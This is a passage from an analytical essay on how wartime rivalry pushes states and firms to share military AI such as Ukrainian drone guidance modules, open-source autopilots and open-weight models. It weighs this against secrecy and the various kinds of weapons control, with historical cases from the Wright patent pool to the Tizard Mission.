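# Wartime pressure to share military AI and its effect on the control of weapons

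## What is shared, with whom, and what it means to control a weapon

Military artificial intelligence is software that does work soldiers used to do themselves, such as finding a tank in drone footage or steering a drone into it after the radio link has gone. Like other software, it costs almost nothing to copy. Armed forces and their suppliers pass it to one another, and some of it was public before any army took an interest. The worry is that this traffic will end in weapons that nobody can keep track of or stop. It comes down to three claims, each resting on the one before:

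1. *Rivalry raises the value of sharing.* A country that is at war, or expects to be, gains more from pooling data, software and designs with its manufacturers and allies than it would in peacetime, and it worries less about who else might end up with them.
2. *Sharing widens access.* What an army gives to some people reaches others it never meant to supply, through capture, theft, resale or plain downloading.
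3. *Wider access weakens control.* The more people hold the parts of a weapon, the less any state, company, commander or court can decide what happens with it.

Any of the three claims could be false on its own. Rivalry gives a country reasons to keep secrets as well as to share. Sharing makes a difference only if the newcomers had no substitute, meaning another way to get about the same capability (theft, a foreign product, their own development). They also need the money, skills and organisation to use what they get. And "control" covers several powers, so wider access may destroy one and leave the others intact. An argument that depends on all three claims is weaker than it feels, because someone who thinks each is 75 percent likely, given the ones before it, should put the whole argument at about 42 percent.

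### One drone and its parts

In September 2025 two Ukrainian companies started mass production of a small attack drone, the Vyriy-10 (Hubina, 2025, *Two Ukrainian companies launch mass production of autonomous drones*). Vyriy makes the aircraft, and The Fourth Law makes the TFL-1, a guidance module that goes inside it. It is a "first-person view" (FPV) drone, which a pilot flies by live video from its front camera and crashes into the target. The drone cost 18,500 hryvnias, which DroneXL (2026) converted to about $448. An army or a manufacturer could share six things in and around such a drone, some much more easily than others.

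Hardware is the least secret part of a drone. The frame, motors, battery, radio and camera are ordinary goods, and an enemy can copy hardware designs within weeks, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

Autopilot code keeps the aircraft level, and more capable versions also fly it along a route. Much of this code is open source, so anyone may read, change and reuse it under a public licence. *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026) notes that Ukrainian makers widely use one such program, Betaflight, in attack drones. The Ukrainian firm ZIR System builds on ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, so that a drone can carry out an uploaded mission with no radio contact.

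The TFL-1 module supplies terminal guidance, software that steers the drone to its target in the last part of the flight, usually by camera and without a radio link. The module consists of a camera and a small computer board, costs $50 to $100, and fits between the rails where the front camera normally sits. In a demonstration for CSIS, the pilot found a moving truck in an enlarged part of the picture and flipped one switch. A red square closed around the truck, and the onboard computer took over. One algorithm followed the truck, a second flew the drone, and a separate neural network kept redrawing the truck's outline as it moved.

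Breaking Defense (2025), citing Bondar, reported that most of the algorithms that guide Ukrainian drones on their final approach derive from free, internationally available open-source models. Developers mostly add the weights, which are the numbers set during training that determine how a model responds to images, and the annotated data used to train it, which consists of images or video with each tank or truck marked and labelled. Ukraine's defence ministry had volunteers and private teams do this labelling to common rules, which covered matters such as image resolution and season. It also set aside a separate test collection that shows the same tank repainted, hidden in a bush or under an anti-drone net. The resulting models are small, each suited to one kind of footage, and have proved more accurate than a single large one. Of all these parts, footage of real enemy equipment is probably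 the hardest to obtain without a war.

Pilots told CSIS that missions with cheap FPV drones usually succeed 10 to 15 percent of the time, and that even very good pilots manage only 30 to 50 percent. Interviewees put the rate at 70 or 80 percent with automatic guidance on the final approach. The Fourth Law claims a two- to fourfold gain. All these numbers come from soldiers and companies with a stake in the technology, so they may well be too high. The training times are harder to dispute: a soldier can learn the automated functions in half an hour to a day. Skill that an army once had to teach each pilot is now partly built into a cheap component that can be mailed.

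The Vyriy drone is not strictly an autonomous weapon, because a pilot selects its targets. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a yearbook chapter from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, gives the common definition of an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without human intervention. But the drone is close to meeting that definition. The Fourth Law was already testing automatic targeting when CSIS interviewed its founder, and a drone that chose its own targets could keep the same airframe and much of the same code.

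### Three degrees of sharing

The narrowest sharing takes place among a country's own manufacturers. Over a dozen major FPV makers had built The Fourth Law's module into their drones by July 2025, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian developer of AI systems for FPV drones attracts funding* (2025). These firms receive a finished component. Ukrainian developers encrypt onboard software to make it hard to reverse-engineer, so having a module does little to help a firm write its own.

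Sharing with chosen allies is wider. Mukhina (2026) reported in *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* that Ukraine, for example, lets up to 12 British firms train models on its battlefield footage inside a protected system that the footage never leaves. Sharing with allies and the trade among domestic firms are both selective sharing, in which the giver picks the recipients and sets conditions, and the public gets nothing.

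Publishing something means releasing it to anyone. The publisher does not choose the recipients and usually never learns who they are. Betaflight and ArduPilot are published, as are open-weight AI models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter without the developer's involvement.

Only publishing a model's weights is fully irreversible. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that people can copy and redistribute released weights indefinitely, and can remove the built-in safeguards by fine-tuning (training the model a little further on new data). A developer can stop publishing new versions but cannot recall the copies people already have.

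Selective sharing is easier to stop. Ukraine could close a foreign firm's account tomorrow, but a model already trained through that account and installed on a drone would keep what it had learned, and so would the firm's engineers.

Even when a shared recognition model cannot be recalled, it becomes less useful over time. Both armies in Ukraine keep changing their decoys and camouflage, so these models need constant retraining on fresh footage. A recipient cut off from new data has an ageing copy, as does anyone who downloaded published weights and has no footage of their own. Ageing limits the use of autopilot code, or of software that follows whatever object the pilot has marked, much less because neither depends on the current appearance of Russian tanks.

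One drone can combine all three degrees of sharing: published flight code, a guidance module sold among domestic firms, and a recognition model trained on footage that allied firms also use. The question of whether a drone has been shared is therefore useful only when asked about each part separately.

### Four kinds of control

In AI research, "loss of control" often has a special sense. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) uses it for AI systems that pursue objectives their operators cannot reliably predict, constrain or override. The control at stake with a shared drone is more ordinary, and it comes in four kinds:

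- **Operational control** is the power of commanders and operators to decide what a weapon attacks and to stop it.
- **Transfer control** is the power of a state to decide who receives a weapon or its technology.
- **Supplier restrictions** are limits that a company sets on how a customer may use its product, by contract or by technical means.
- **Legal accountability** is the possibility of making a particular person, company or state answer for an unlawful attack.

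With the VGI-9, another Ukrainian guidance system, a pilot who has locked a drone on to a truck can still adjust the drone's flight path slightly while the radio link lasts. Once jamming cuts the link, the drone continues without the pilot, and nobody can call off the attack if a civilian car pulls up beside the truck. Operational control is lost for the rest of the flight. The other three kinds of control remain: the state still decides who may buy the drone, the maker's terms still apply, and an investigator could find out who chose the target. Sharing did not cause the loss of operational control, which would also have happened with a module that its maker had never shown to anyone.

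Suppose a drone of this kind comes down unexploded behind Russian lines. Russian engineers can copy the airframe, so transfer control over that part has failed. The VGI-9 requires a PIN before each mission, which keeps a captor from using the targeting function, and encryption slows anyone trying to rebuild the software. The capture doesn't affect how Ukrainian crews fly their own drones.

Transfer controls can restrict hardware while leaving the code uncontrolled. In 2026 the Pentagon had to slow a drone contest because Ukrainian companies faced export hurdles and visa waits (Greenberg, 2026, *Export hurdles and visa waits for Ukrainian companies force Pentagon to slow*). Even a friendly military had to wait to test Ukrainian drones, while anyone could download the flight-control software Betaflight immediately.

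Supplier restrictions differ from the other kinds of control because they can conflict with operational control. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that private firms increasingly manage the digital infrastructure that militaries depend on. A firm that can limit how a military uses its service takes some of the decision away from commanders. SpaceX, for example, tried to keep Ukraine from using Starlink, its satellite internet service, for offensive operations. Ukrainian ground troops reported only minor disruption, the security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin (2023) wrote in *Open Source Technology and Public-Private Innovation*. A stricter supplier might have disrupted their operations much more.

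An open-weight model gives the army more control and the supplier less. Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibited military use, but Chinese military users allegedly adopted them anyway, according to Özcan and colleagues. The US military reportedly uses Llama as well. Meta lost its say over what the model does, and no company can switch off a copy that an army runs itself. Whether wider access weakens control therefore depends on whose control is meant.

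Legal accountability can be missing even when other kinds of control are present. Scientific American's *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction* describes an "accountability gap", meaning that if people no longer know which targets a weapon will select, nobody may be responsible for the deaths. The Vyriy drone does not create this gap while a pilot picks the truck. A drone that picked its own target might, even if its army had kept track of every unit. A militia that flies a copied drone by hand has full operational control of it but may be beyond the reach of any court.

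### Where the argument came from

The best-known early version is the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter*, which AI and robotics researchers launched at a conference in July 2015 and which has since gathered more than 34,000 signatures. The signatories predicted that autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". They argued that these weapons, unlike nuclear ones, need no costly or rare raw materials, so once one major power pushed ahead, the others would mass-produce them cheaply, and the weapons would eventually reach the black market, terrorists and warlords. The letter called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. The signatories attributed the spread to cheap manufacture and did not mention governments pooling designs or anyone publishing code. They also excluded remotely piloted drones for which humans make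 all the targeting decisions, such as a Vyriy whose pilot picks the target.

Cronin's *Power to the People* (2020) separates closed technological revolutions, in which governments and specialists can restrict expensive inventions such as nuclear weapons, from open ones, in which ordinary people buy the new technology and tinker with it. Her main example is dynamite, which Alfred Nobel patented in 1867. Buyers in Oregon could get it for 36 cents a pound, and it set off the first worldwide wave of modern terrorism, which killed or injured thousands of civilians. In an article of the same year, *Technology and Strategic Surprise*, Cronin dates the present open period to 1993, when the United States deliberately opened maturing information technologies to global commercial development. Because the United States did this in peacetime, in the confidence that followed the Cold War, the case is good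 evidence that sharing widens access but not that rivalry causes sharing.

In *ISSF Roundtable XII-14* (Law, Avant and colleagues, 2021), the political scientist Deborah Avant objected that Cronin's book neglects the harm states do with new technology, and that low cost and ease of use serve benign purposes as readily as lethal ones. She also asked why the book concentrates on dynamite and the Kalashnikov. Cronin answered that the book is about non-state groups, that it does describe abuses by states, and that it examines explosives that never caught on, such as guncotton. She had chosen the two main cases for their outsized effect. That is a fair way to study how a weapon spreads, but it cannot show how often an open technology has effects as large as dynamite's.

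The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms*, a 2022 essay for the World Economic Forum, brought the argument down to civilian drones. With open-source AI and light onboard processors, he wrote, people could convert camera drones into autonomous weapons, and once someone had adapted the software there would be no practical way to stop it spreading. Small numbers worried him less, since armed groups can already fly drones by remote control. His fear was of large numbers: a small group has few pilots, and autonomous weapons need none. (The Vyriy drone still needs a pilot to choose each target, so that limit has loosened without disappearing.)

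Russell proposed controlling the aircraft instead of the code, through customer checks by manufacturers, hardware kill switches, and monitoring for anyone stockpiling components. He also wanted remotely piloted weapons built with no connection between the onboard processor and the firing circuit, so that a software change could not make them autonomous. Moving transfer controls from software to hardware looks harder now than it did in 2022, because Ukrainian companies built more than 1.5 million FPV drones in 2024 alone. In Russell's own example of failure, which involved no shared code, Kargu drones made by the Turkish firm STM reached non-state fighters in Libya and were used there in 2020 despite an arms embargo, according to the UN.

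War as a cause of openness is mostly missing from these earlier versions. Cronin came closest in her 2023 essay on Ukraine, where she credited the country's survival largely to quick public-private innovation with accessible technology and urged Western governments to help speed up that innovation. She also expected that some of those watching, from individual criminals to authoritarian regimes, would one day use open-access technologies against innocent people.

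## Why war pushes armed forces and suppliers to share, and why it also pushes them to keep secrets

A government that gives a drone design to a second factory gets more drones, but it also gives enemy spies another place to steal the design. War increases both the benefit and the risk, so wartime urgency alone does not show that the pressure to share outweighs the pressure to keep secrets. Much depends on who gains from sharing a particular thing and how soon the enemy could use it.

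### What sharing brings, and to whom

The most obvious gain from sharing designs is higher output. A single plant can make only so many drones, and an enemy can bomb it. When several plants work from the same drawings, the army gets more drones of one type, and its crews need only one course of training and one set of spares. The firm that designed the drone may lose orders to other makers, so governments like to settle the rights early, as the United States did in 1917 when it pushed aircraft makers into a patent pool. The *SkyFoundry Act of 2025*, a bill that reached the House of Representatives that September, would set up a government programme to make drones. According to the text on Congress.wiki, the government would have to secure at least "Government purpose rights" in whatever it developed jointly with contractors, so that it could keep producing and modifying the drones. The Army's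 plan, as Aviation Today (2026) described it, divides the work among government plants, with frames made in Illinois, electronics and motors in Pennsylvania, and propellers in Texas, so the plants would have to work from compatible drawings.

Higher output does not always require sharing. In *Scaling Drone Manufacturing Through the Gigafactory Model*, Lund and Obeng (2025) studied a model in which one company makes almost everything in a single huge plant and does not need to share its drawings. They concluded that standard subsystems are the most direct way to achieve economies of scale. But battery cells, rare-earth magnets and some electronics still come largely from China and other countries outside the alliance, and building one big plant does not change that. Lund and Obeng recommended producing the standard parts centrally and the scarce ones at more scattered sites.

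Sharing can also speed up the correction of faults. Suppose a guidance module loses trucks that drive into shade. One manufacturer may take weeks to notice, while a dozen who fit the same module will soon hear about it from their customers. They can report the fault without seeing any code, so even a closed component like the TFL-1 benefits from faster detection. If the dozen firms can also read the code, any of them can write the repair. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025), an economic study of why companies publish language models, compares open AI development with ironmaking in Britain's Cleveland district in the nineteenth century, where companies freely exchanged improvements to blast furnaces. Progress in both cases depends on trial and error, and one firm's failed trial can save another the expense of repeating it. Habibi also found that language model researchers became markedly more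 active after Meta released LLaMA. For an army at war, the value of that extra work would depend partly on how much of it reached its own side first.

Armed forces want parts from different firms to work together, and they want to be free to drop a firm that overcharges. Common interfaces help with both. The US Air Force is developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly beside crewed fighters. The government owns the interface between the jets' software and their airframes, called the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* describes its use across several vendors' aircraft. Such an interface fixes how the software that plans the flight exchanges messages with the aircraft, and each firm can keep its own code secret.

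Defense One's *Flight tests validate mix-and-match approach to robot-wingman autonomy* (2026) reports tests in which Collins software flew on a General Atomics aircraft and Shield AI software flew on an Anduril aircraft. The Air Force hopes this approach will "break vendor lock", in the words of Edwards Air Force Base's *Edwards mission benefits from Air Force move to CCA open architecture*. The tests show that a firm other than the aircraft's maker can supply the software, but not yet that the Air Force could swap one package for another on the same aircraft, as it would need to do in a dispute with a vendor. The Air Force is nevertheless buying as if it could make that swap. In June 2026 it chose General Atomics and Anduril to build the aircraft, while Anduril, Shield AI and Collins continued competing to supply the software, according to Mehta and Marrow (2026), in *Air Force picks General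 Atomics, Anduril to build first CCA drone wingmen*.

The Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon, also recommended requiring common software and hardware standards for smaller drones, so that assemblies from one maker would work in another maker's drone. An enemy learns little from the interface itself, but software is more valuable to steal when it works in many airframes.

Allies may offer money, orders or knowledge in exchange for access. The U.S. Army's *Drone Marketplace goes live, expands functionality* describes an online shop for American military drones that now serves allied governments too. Foreign orders could help the makers a good deal, because small batches push up costs. The Defense Innovation Board met one vendor that had delivered about 1,000 drones in a year without a single order above 100. An ally that buys finished drones doesn't get the design drawings.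 Ukraine is short of money but has a lot of combat footage, so it offers access to the footage instead.

Companies can also gain from giving things away, because a firm whose format everyone adopts can sell products that fit it. Habibi cites earlier research in which firms publish software to set a standard, to show their technical skill, or to draw users towards products they charge for. The Air Force also wants a standard, but one that no vendor owns.

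### Free patents, with conditions

The United States has also begun letting companies use its own defence inventions. In January 2026 the War Department (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, announced a "Patent Holiday" that lets companies try out selected patents from its laboratories free for two years. The first batch held about 400 patents, including a Navy system for tracking drones and some new Army mortar fuses, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO offers industry free use of 400 patents from gov't labs*. The law firm Steptoe later counted more than 500. Several companies can hold a licence to the same patent, but none may sell products based on it during the trial.

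Take-up of the Pentagon's Patent Holiday has been modest. In May Joseph Jewell, the assistant secretary for science and technology, said at an AI expo that companies had signed out nine patents and that 52 applications were in progress, according to DefenseScoop's *New S&T chief supplies update on DOD’s pilot program* (2026). In June the Army added a $1 million contest for small firms that commercialise its inventions, according to Edwards's *Army Unveils xTech|Inversion Competition to Drive IP Commercialization* (2026). The Pentagon was still promoting the Patent Holiday in October, in a release that Newsroom America reposted.

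The scheme gives companies permission to use the patented inventions. Patents are public, so Chinese engineers could already read these before January, and the Pentagon left its classified patents out. Steptoe warned that export controls may cover unpublished improvements that companies make during the trial, and that the patent office may put a secrecy order on a company's own application if the invention is sensitive enough. A firm could therefore start from a free public patent and develop an invention that it isn't allowed to disclose.

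Rivalry with China seems to be partly behind the Patent Holiday, which Steptoe presents as a way to fill the gap left by American restrictions on Chinese drones. But Emil Michael, the official who launched the scheme, called the Pentagon's existing income from patents "infinitesimal", and many of the inventions had gone unused. The scheme is therefore weak evidence that rivalry makes states share what they value.

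### What sharing costs

Every recipient of a design is another place it can leak from. Suppose, for illustration, that each firm holding a design has an independent 5 percent chance a year of having it stolen. If twelve firms hold it, the chance of at least one theft in a year is about 46 percent. Capture on the battlefield adds to the risk. Countries on both sides copy their adversaries' weapons, and American engineers modelled their LUCAS attack drone on Iran's Shahed.

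Sharing can also give away the advantage of surprise. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long studied when states show rivals a secret military capability in peacetime. A state that reveals a capability gains politically, because rivals can only fear what they know about, but it may lose the advantage in battle. They found that states reveal more readily when the capability can be duplicated and when the adversary may have no good countermeasure. Recognition software does badly on the second condition, because an enemy that holds the model's weights can test paint, netting and decoys against it on a computer until it no longer detects the tank. Secrecy also leaves very few officials with a full picture of both their own side's secret programmes and the enemy's. According to War on the Rocks, these officials are usually senior and very busy, which makes it hard for them to think through what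 to reveal.

Companies object to sharing because they would lose revenue. The Defense Innovation Board observed that hardware development had slowed, many capable firms had entered the market, and prices had started a "race to the bottom". The military wants cheap drones, but the board warned that investors will stop funding firms that bring no return. Forcing a firm to give its design to competitors could increase drone production this year but reduce the number of new designs later. The Patent Holiday raises the same problem on a smaller scale. Steptoe advised companies to document what they already know before the trial begins, because the government may acquire rights in the improvements they make.

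Finally, governments want to control a technology they regard as strategic. A company may prefer to sell to everyone, including firms in rival states, and a government that has let the company take the lead in developing the technology may find it hard to object.

### When sharing pays: an illustration

Put as an inequality, sharing pays when

**gain in one's own output > enemy's gain from copying.**

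The numbers that follow are invented. Count both gains in guidance modules, and let *L* be the module's useful life in months. New factories need *s* months to start up and then add *a* modules a month. The enemy needs *d* months to copy the design and then builds *b* a month. Sharing pays when

***a* × (*L* − *s*) > *b* × (*L* − *d*)**

where either side counts as zero if the module is obsolete before production starts.

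Suppose the new factories start production after one month and add 10,000 modules a month, while the enemy, which has more industry, starts building copies after six months and makes 15,000 a month. If the module is obsolete in three months, sharing yields 10,000 × 2 = 20,000 extra modules, and the enemy gets nothing because its copy arrives three months too late. If the module stays useful for five years, sharing yields 10,000 × 59 = 590,000 extra modules, but the enemy builds 15,000 × 54 = 810,000, so secrecy is the better choice. With these numbers, the two sides gain equally if the module stays useful for 16 months.

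A short useful life makes a design safer to share only if the enemy takes long enough to copy it. Suppose the government publishes the three-month design instead of giving it to selected factories, so the enemy can start production sooner, after one month. Even if the government's own gain stays at 20,000, the enemy now gains 15,000 × 2 = 30,000.

The five-year result is just as fragile. Guidance modules fly into enemy territory, and some land intact. If captured modules would have let the enemy start production after twelve months anyway, sharing only brings that forward by six months, which gains the enemy 90,000 modules, compared with 590,000 for the government. The right-hand side should count only what the enemy could not have got through a substitute. By this reasoning, there is little point in trying to keep the module itself secret for long, since the army sends modules into enemy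 territory every day. The annotated footage and the training code are better candidates for secrecy because they stay at home.

The sum gives a module the same value for both sides, which is rarely accurate. A more serious problem is that it counts only two parties, so the inequality stays the same even if a militia builds from the same design four years later. A government fighting for survival may be right to ignore that possibility, but other people will be harmed if it happens.

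The numbers also differ between war and peacetime rivalry. In a war both sides adapt quickly, so *L* is short, and an extra module this month may save a position. In a long peacetime competition weapons stay in service for years, nobody needs the extra output immediately, and the rival has plenty of time to copy.

### Private competence and state control

Johansen and Kruck (2025), in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, offer a theory of how states manage private innovators that gives more weight to the pressure for secrecy than the argument about sharing does. In their account, a state can't have both the most competent firms and the tightest control, because companies now have much of the relevant skill and innovate best when the state leaves them alone. Companies left alone may neglect what the state wants, or develop and sell things it doesn't want, including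 to rivals.

Rapid technical change widens the companies' lead over officials, which pushes the state towards loose rules. Strong geopolitical competition makes the state less willing to let companies act independently, which pushes it towards command. Combining these two pressures gives four modes of control, and Johansen and Kruck match each to a period in the American development of autonomous weapons.

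| Mode of control | What the state does | Technical change | Geopolitical competition | US period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative capacity-building | Pools its own research capacity with that of firms | Moderate | Moderate | 1990s |
| Soft regulation | Relies on voluntary guidelines and flexible contracts | Strong | Moderate | 2000s to mid-2010s |
| Centralised capacity-building | Builds up its own capacity so that it needs firms less | Moderate | Strong | Mid- to late 2010s |
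| Hard regulation | Buys from firms under binding rules, with monitoring and penalties | Strong | Strong | Early 2020s |

In the 1990s the United States spent about thirteen times as much on defence as China, and AI research was only just recovering from a slump. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, worked alongside universities and firms. Between 2000 and 2010 the yearly number of AI patents almost tripled. Companies took the lead, and the US government mostly let them write their own rules. The Army relied so heavily on Boeing in one programme, Future Combat Systems, that officials had trouble overseeing the programme and eventually cancelled it.

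The United States spent about seven times as much as China on defence in 2010, but only 3.7 times as much in 2015. The Pentagon responded by investing in its own laboratories, and in 2018 it set up a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. This also disappointed, partly because companies were better at attracting talent. In the early 2020s, when the pressures to share and to keep secrets were both strong, the government bought more from private firms and restricted them more. It banned exports of AI chips to China, kept a list of vetted drones, and stopped federal agencies from buying Chinese drones.

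Johansen and Kruck point out that party politics explains these shifts poorly. The hands-off approach began under George W. Bush and continued in Barack Obama's first term, while centralisation reached its height under Donald Trump. This counts in the theory's favour, but each of the four combinations occurs only once, in one country, and the match depends on how one labels the periods. Johansen and Kruck treat technical change in the mid- to late 2010s as moderate, mainly because the number of AI patents levelled off. Yet Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. If those years count as a time of rapid change, the theory wrongly predicts hard regulation for them.

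Rivalry with China led Washington to control private innovators more tightly, and the push towards openness came from the speed of the technology. This seems to contradict part of the claim that rivalry raises the value of sharing, but tighter control is compatible with more sharing at home. Under hard regulation, the Pentagon brought in more private firms while it cut off Chinese ones. The common interface for drone wingmen fits this pattern well, since it lets more companies take part while the government sets the terms. The theory does not support the idea that rivalry leads states to publish. None of the four periods includes a war against an equal opponent, so the evidence cannot show what a country in Ukraine's position would do.

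### Helping an enemy's enemy

States have sometimes shared technology far more dangerous than drone software. *Exporting the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009) examines why states provide sensitive nuclear assistance, such as help designing a bomb or building the plants that make its explosive material. The data covered transfers from 1951 to 2000, according to Good Authority's *Why Do States Share Nuclear Secrets?* (2008).

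How much a state loses when a recipient of its help gets nuclear weapons depends on power projection, which Kroenig (2010) defines as the ability to invade the recipient with ground troops. A state that could invade loses a lot. It can no longer invade safely, its threats carry less weight, and it may be drawn into regional crises. It must also monitor the new nuclear power, and allies with their own nuclear weapons need its protection less. A state that could never have invaded loses almost none of this, and may even gain if the recipient's weapons constrain a stronger rival.

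Kroenig therefore expects nuclear help to come from states that are weak relative to the recipient, share an enemy with it, and do not rely on a superpower for their own security. France's help to Israel from 1959 to 1965 is the clearest example. In a review of Kroenig's book, the historian Wellerstein (2012) agreed that the archives support this case: France saw Egypt as a threat because of Egypt's actions in Algeria, and a nuclear Israel would give Egypt something else to worry about.

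Wellerstein was less convinced by the case of Pakistan, whose scientist A. Q. Khan ran a network that supplied Iran, North Korea and Libya. Kroenig found that economic motives explain little, but a sum that is trivial for a state can be very tempting to the individuals who arrange the sale. Pakistan was also so divided that it is unclear whose strategy the state was following. The same doubt seems to apply to the Soviet Union's help to China in the 1950s, since a neighbouring superpower had more reason than most to fear a Chinese bomb. Kroenig's claims are about likelihood, so a few exceptions don't refute them, but such exceptions do make it risky to predict any single transfer.

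This supports the argument better than anything in Johansen and Kruck. Here rivalry does lead states to spread a dangerous technology, and Kroenig's companion article, *Importing the Bomb*, found that such transfers are an important cause of nuclear proliferation. The same logic predicts restraint by the strongest states. The United States can send troops almost anywhere, so it should be wary of spreading any weapon that makes invasion harder, and should press the states that depend on it to be wary too. Ukraine has no prospect of invading Britain, and both regard Russia as a threat, so Kroenig's logic would predict that Ukraine shares footage with British firms. The logic probably applies less strongly to drones than to nuclear weapons, because one more drone design changes the balance of power much less and a refused buyer can often buy elsewhere.

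Kroenig's logic applies only to selective sharing, because a state that helps its enemy's enemy has to be able to choose who gets the help. It can't choose if it publishes what it shares.

Rivalry can spread technology even when no government wants to help another. Gheorghe (2019) argues in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* that buyers can play competing suppliers off against one another, and that great powers restrain suppliers best when one power dominates and find it harder when several compete. On this account, rivalry weakens control over transfers by breaking up the group that would have enforced it. This mechanism is separate from an army's wish to pool designs.

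### Why a company would publish its model

Companies and volunteers do most of the publishing, so its causes may have little to do with war. In Habibi's economic model, a company with a new language model can publish it permanently or keep it closed for another period and sell access. Publishing lets outsiders improve the model, which makes the company's own products better, while keeping it closed earns fees from other firms' products.

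Whether a company publishes its model or charges fees for it depends on the company's share of all the products that could use the model. A company with a tiny share gains little from outside improvements and would rather have the fees. A company that owns nearly all the products also gains little from publishing, because its own engineers matter far more than outside volunteers. Companies in between have the strongest reason to publish. Habibi argues that even the largest technology companies fall in this middle range, because language models have so many uses.

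Habibi's data on major releases also suggest that companies publish their models when they are behind or roughly level with competitors, and keep them closed once they are well ahead. A model that scored 10 points higher than the best open one on a 100-point benchmark was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to be open. This is a correlation, and the data include no military buyers. In the theoretical model, a company with a big lead may even want to make the open community less effective.

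A defence ministry does not fit neatly on Habibi's curve. It uses a large share of the military products built on a technology, as a dominant company would, but it has far fewer programmers and earns almost nothing from licences. It should therefore want its suppliers to be much more open than they want to be. This is roughly what has happened with the drone wingmen, where the government owns the interface and each vendor keeps its software to itself.

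Habibi's account suggests that companies have commercial reasons for releasing models that anyone can download. Mark Zuckerberg said Meta was investing in generative AI to build it into every Meta product, and he did not expect LLaMA to earn much soon. An army that downloads such a model benefits from a decision a company made for its own reasons. If the best models tend to stay closed, the army will usually get one slightly behind the best.

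## When earlier wars pooled weapons technology and when they withheld it

This section covers six well-known cases from earlier wars, three in which governments shared weapons technology and three in which they withheld it. The cases show what decided each choice and whether anyone regained control of the technology afterwards. They are not a representative sample, so they cannot show how often war leads to sharing.

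### Permission to build aircraft

The United States entered the First World War without an acceptable combat aircraft of its own design, and its aircraft makers had been suing one another over the Wright brothers' patents. *Fighting Against the 'Air Trust' Stigma* describes how the owners of the Wright and Curtiss patents reached a settlement by negotiating with the government and setting up the Manufacturers Aircraft Association on 24 July 1917. The association ran a pool that soon held nearly 200 patents, so the government no longer had to bargain over each one or fight long cases in the Court of Claims.

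*The Wright/Smithsonian Controversy* recounts that the government warned it could take the patents away, and that it gave Wright-Martin and Curtiss contracts worth millions of dollars when they agreed to the pool in June. Curtiss, whose lawyer had written the agreement, gained the most, because members dropped their infringement claims against one another. Critics attacked the pool at once, but it lasted until 1975, when the Justice Department negotiated its end.

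War clearly broke a deadlock here. But like the Pentagon's Patent Holiday, the pool gave manufacturers permission to use patents without giving them technical knowledge. Great Patent's *The Wright Brothers' Patent Nearly Grounded American Aviation* acknowledges that some economists doubt the patents had blocked manufacturers. If those economists are right, the pool solved a smaller problem than the government thought.

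### Britain and the United States, 1940 and 1946

Early in 1940 the physicist Sir Henry Tizard proposed sharing Britain's radar secrets with the Americans so that American factories could help make the equipment. Winston Churchill and the radar pioneer Robert Watson-Watt opposed this, according to Bournemouth University's *The Tizzard Mission*. By July France had fallen, and the proposal had become much more appealing. In September Tizard and six others were in Washington with blueprints and prototypes.

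The most valuable thing they brought was the cavity magnetron, a generator of very short radio waves that was small enough to hold in one hand and hundreds of times more powerful than any other in use. On 19 September, members of the team told Alfred Loomis, of the American committee for military research, about the device at a Washington hotel. WETA's *The Tizard Mission* (2015) notes that the US Naval Research Laboratory also demonstrated its own equipment to the British. Britain was still taking a large risk, because Pearl Harbor was more than a year away and, as Evanson points out in *The Tizard Mission*, nobody knew whether the United States would join the war.

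Britain could not have taken the knowledge back once it had shared it, but the risk turned out well and it had no reason to want to. The two countries went on to develop microwave radar together, and Brittain's *The magnetron and the beginnings of the microwave age* calls the magnetron the key to the Allies' success with radar.

Six years later the United States stopped sharing its atomic research with Britain. The two countries had pooled their work on the atomic bomb under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, and each had promised not to use the bomb without the other's consent. Senator Brien McMahon's bill to put the American programme under civilian control at first allowed some exchange of scientific information with other countries. President Truman signed the bill in August 1946 as the Atomic Energy Act. Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* reports that, by then,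 anyone who passed on "restricted data", including civilian data, could face the death penalty. Britain lost its access to the programme and its say over the bomb's use, and began contingency plans to make its own plutonium.

Part of the explanation is that the wartime agreement was secret. McMahon later apologised to Churchill, the UK Defence Journal reports, and told him that the Act would never have passed if the agreement had been known in 1946. During talks on a replacement in the spring of 1946, according to a U.S. State Department record, American negotiators objected that the British proposal changed the basis of the cooperation and that the United Nations Charter would therefore oblige them to report it.

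The cut-off may have been less complete than the law required. Automatic Ballpoint's blog essay *Underground Testing* (2010) argues that close cooperation on atomic weapons continued unofficially until Congress relaxed the law in 1958.

In 1940 Britain shared weapons technology because it was in danger of defeat and wanted the use of American factories. Britain was still an ally in 1946, but the United States had the bomb, the factories and no war to win, so it no longer needed to share. This fits Kroenig's finding that the strongest states are the most careful with nuclear technology. It also limits the claim that rivalry raises the value of sharing, because rivalry with the Soviet Union was already growing when Congress stopped the sharing of nuclear technology with Britain.

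### Weapons that commanders would not use

"Window" was the British code name for strips of metallised paper cut to a length that reflected radar strongly. A bundle weighing a few pounds, thrown from a bomber, gave an echo almost like that of another bomber. The Chiefs of Staff approved it in April 1942. They withdrew permission after Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, pointed out that it would also blind night-fighter radar, including Britain's if the Germans copied it.

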